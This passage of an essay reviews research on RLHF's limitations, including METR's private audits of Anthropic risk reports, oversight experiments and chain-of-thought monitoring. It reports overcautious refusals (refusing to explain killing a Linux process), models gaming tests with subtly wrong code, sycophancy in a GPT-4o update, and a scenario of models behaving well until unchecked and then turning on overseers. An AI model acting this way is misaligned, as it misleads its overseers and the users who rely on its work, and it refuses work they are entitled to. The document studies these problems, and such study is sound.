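The survey proposed disclosing sensitive details privately to auditors, and Anthropic's August report provides a test of that approach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version and published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In March, it had reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

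Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After they saw examples withheld from the public version, Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence had suggested.

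This is a success for private disclosure, since readers of the public report alone would have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers checked the company's argument using only its internal report, without independent access to the underlying training records, so we can learn little from the review about raters or reward models.

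Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems from October almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis. It kept the right to redact non-public information, and in November it heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

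Casper and colleagues had this worry in mind. Here the safety evidence was hard to separate from the commercial secrets because the risk was fast progress itself. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) gives an example of what the public missed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

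Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor private disclosure, which can't create public trust by itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Disclosing the RLHF details listed in the survey would help a little, because an auditor can check an agreement rate against the raters' records, or a published loss function against the training code, more easily than they can confirm that a model is aligned.

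## How the survey was received, and what later experiments found

The survey's first readers mostly liked it. When the authors announced it on a forum in 2023, one reader said it filled a big gap, because apart from Segerie's post they had found only short, informal explanations of RLHF's problems. Another agreed with many of its opinions but complained that it lacked several key citations, including the reader's own papers. An author promised to consider adding them.

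The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the survey in its newsletter and highlighted two problems. The first was whose approval RLHF maximizes. The Center suggested recruiting more varied evaluators, and noted that maximizing expected approval ignores other ways of combining preferences, such as giving priority to worse-off users. The second was deception, since an AI that knows more than its evaluators can earn reward by repeating their mistakes. The newsletter didn't mention the disclosure proposals. The survey was published in a journal in 2023, and Casper and colleagues presented it as a poster at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference.

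### The "capabilities capture" charge

In their forum post, the authors wrote that RLHF could have been a stepping stone to sturdier alignment methods but had undergone a sort of "capabilities capture", meaning that its effect on what AI could do had become more prominent than its effect on safety.

Christiano's case for RLHF as a "basic solution" rested on the same plan to get a simple method working and then move on to harder problems. The disagreement is over whether the field moved on. By mid-2023 RLHF was part of every leading chatbot, while debate and recursive reward modeling were still research projects. That fits the charge, but RLHF could be commercially useful and still be a necessary first step. The charge also depends on how quickly chatbots would have improved without RLHF, which nobody can observe.

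### Three disagreements about RLHF

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the survey's list of technical problems as background, but they think the goals are also flawed. Developers often ask evaluators to prefer replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers who proposed these criteria in 2021 chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable", and Anthropic later let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Better reward models would match these goals more precisely, but the goals would still be vague.

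The goals can also conflict. A model that has learned too much caution may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object that asking evaluators which reply is "less harmful" tolerates harm. This objection is weak, because a reward model that learns from such comparisons can score a third, harmless reply above both. They argue more convincingly that a model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that context, however reliable its answer is. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's related finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

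The best reply to the general argument is that any way of training an assistant requires somebody to decide what counts as harm. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want developers to study the users and institutions around a model as well as the model.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more hopeful. In a 2023 essay they argued that AI is easy to control, and easier than people are. RLHF and similar methods directly adjust the connections in a neural network to improve its behavior, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope expected this advantage to last even with superhuman AI, because each controllable generation could help people control the next.

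Samuel Marks, one of the survey's authors, replied to them, though not on the survey's behalf. Marks was also very optimistic about AI that isn't much smarter than the smartest people. For AI well beyond that level, Marks saw reasonable hopes that each generation could help align the next, but no concrete plan that would justify putting the risk of failure below 1%. Another commenter said this process could fail if models behaved well until they received tasks that people can't check, and then turned against their overseers. Developers might still get useful work out of such models under heavy monitoring, but couldn't trust the models to align their successors.

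Belrose answered that the argument covers any AI whose internals developers can adjust directly, whether or not it resembles a language model. That seems right, but being able to adjust a network helps only if developers know which changes to make, and in RLHF that information comes from human judgments. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can judge difficult work.

The third disagreement is about whether criticism of RLHF still matters. In more recent forum debates, some participants have said that no leading developer uses plain RLHF any more, so critics should address the methods that replaced it.

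### What has joined RLHF

One of those methods is AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better of two replies, often according to a written list of principles. Developers then train the reward model on these choices. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that AI feedback costs a tenth as much as human ranking. Developers also use rewards based on automatic checks, such as comparing the answer to a math problem with a known solution.

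These methods have reduced the role of human feedback but haven't eliminated it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared against Anthropic's "production-grade" human labels and noted that checkable rewards are unavailable for most tasks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison quotes OpenAI's 2025 description of its process, which begins with training on ideal responses written by people. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, from February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues still described language model training as often relying on human labels and feedback.

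The table shows which of the survey's ten fundamental limitations should carry over. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from experiments.

| Limitation | AI feedback with written principles | Automatically checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Smaller if the AI judges better than people, but someone must check the AI | Disappears where a reliable check exists |
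| People can be misled | The policy can mislead the AI judge instead | Mostly disappears, though checks can miss errors |
| Cost against quality of feedback | Smaller | Smaller once someone has built the check |
| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Smaller, since AI can write detailed criticism cheaply | Remains, since a pass or fail carries little information |
| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Remains | Matters little for right-or-wrong tasks |
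| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Remains, since someone chooses the principles | Matters little for right-or-wrong tasks |
| Reward models misgeneralize | Remains | Disappears if there is no reward model |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Remains | Remains where bad work can pass the check |
| Policies misgeneralize | Remains | Remains |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Remains | Remains |

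Automatic checks remove the most limitations, but only on tasks where such checks exist. Written principles can cover other tasks, but they raise the question of who should write them and how. One forum participant argued that a developer can't write good principles without confronting hard problems in moral philosophy. Another replied that an AI only needs to behave at least as well as the people it replaces and avoid irreversible mistakes, which doesn't require having solved ethics. This reply is convincing for ordinary jobs, but less so for an AI with more power than any person in the same role would have.

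### Judging work that people can't check

Several of Hase's later experiments relate to the claim that people can't judge difficult tasks well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether people might need to judge only easy tasks. They trained open models on easy questions with correct answers, sometimes by putting ten examples in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college science and math. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including grade level and the number of reasoning steps.

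Their main measure was the share of the "supervision gap" that easy examples closed:

share recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it has been trained on easy questions, hard questions or none. If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

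The actual figure was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the gap in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Easy examples sometimes did better than hard ones, for instance when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Hase and colleagues suggested that easy questions bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. They concluded that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought".

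This finding narrows the survey's claim, at least for questions with right answers. But the researchers could score the test only because people already knew the answers to all the hard questions. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, and that the models may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

Wen and colleagues, whose coauthors include Hase and Marks, went further and used no human labels. Their algorithm starts by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, asks the pretrained model which label best fits the labels so far, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both counting as correct. It accepts changes that raise this score, and occasionally others:

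U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. The algorithm can also correct earlier labels.

A model trained on the resulting labels judged math solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. The figures for common misconceptions were 90.9% and 92.0%. Training on the algorithm's labels gave 68.0% accuracy at picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies, while training on human labels gave 65.5%. The researchers thought this was "too good to be true", so they deleted the correct labels from the data file and ran the experiment again. One coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code.

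They then used the method to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. However, another reward model scored the results, so the test could miss flaws that reward models share. The experiment gives Christiano's position some support, because it replaces the human labels but builds on the rest of the RLHF process.

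The method did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to the sun. It would probably have the same trouble with unusual personal tastes, so it doesn't address the survey's concern about diverse values. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Pretraining gives a model a good sense of which combinations of answers are plausible, and favoring coherent answers guards against overfitting. Because that sense comes from the pretraining data, the process as a whole isn't fully unsupervised.

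Canavan and colleagues tested these two approaches, training on easy tasks and training without labels, under less ideal conditions. When they added a distraction to math problems by saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they tried to get the methods to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Most methods were also about as confident on contested political claims as on math.

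In another test, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe ones. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method would rank a safe command sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75. It had learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with a smaller one.

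No method did reliably well, so the survey's claim regains some support. However, the models were much weaker than the best of 2026, and the tests left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used. The more lasting problem is that people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed.

### Whether stated reasoning reveals reward hacking

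Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can inspect the reasoning as well as the answer. Hase told Filan in 2024 that such explanations can be unreliable. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in the prompt without a matching increase in how often their reasoning discloses this. Rewarding each reasoning step, an improvement Casper and colleagues had suggested, doesn't solve the problem because a model can produce steps that only look logical.

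In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to train models to be more open about what influenced their answers. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to be explicit about the cue's influence and was then trained on the new version.

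On a set of logic questions, the monitor at first caught only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer. After the model was trained, the monitor caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user who had eaten a spouse's donut suggested that this was fine. The trained model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," which let the monitor detect that the model was still being sycophantic.

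The training barely helped with cues against an answer, and larger models were not reliably more open before training. Hase and Potts also had the monitor predict answers to related questions without cues. In two of four such tests, the monitor's predictions improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because the model's reasoning explained them better. They acknowledge that their cues are artificial. The experiment does not challenge the survey's claim about reward hacking, since the training makes one kind of bad behavior easier to see without making it rarer. It suggests that reading a model's reasoning is a poor safety measure unless developers have trained the model to be open.

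### Misled evaluators

The survey's claim that evaluators can be misled has held up best. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, compared people's judgments with the correct answers before and after RLHF. It used ordinary training, whereas earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. According to Canavan and colleagues' summary, the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

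In the programming task, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The study also found that success at detecting deliberate deception does not reliably predict success at detecting this unintended kind.

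A commercial example followed on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

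This supports the survey's warning about free feedback from users more directly than it supports a case against RLHF as a whole, since another reward signal had been limiting the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but that OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because its other results were positive. Those results included small trials with users, who could have liked the flattery for the same reason users had rewarded it in training.

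In November 2026 Christiano raised concerns similar to those in the survey. He warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The programs that passed faulty tests and the GPT-4o update both show that training can have this effect.
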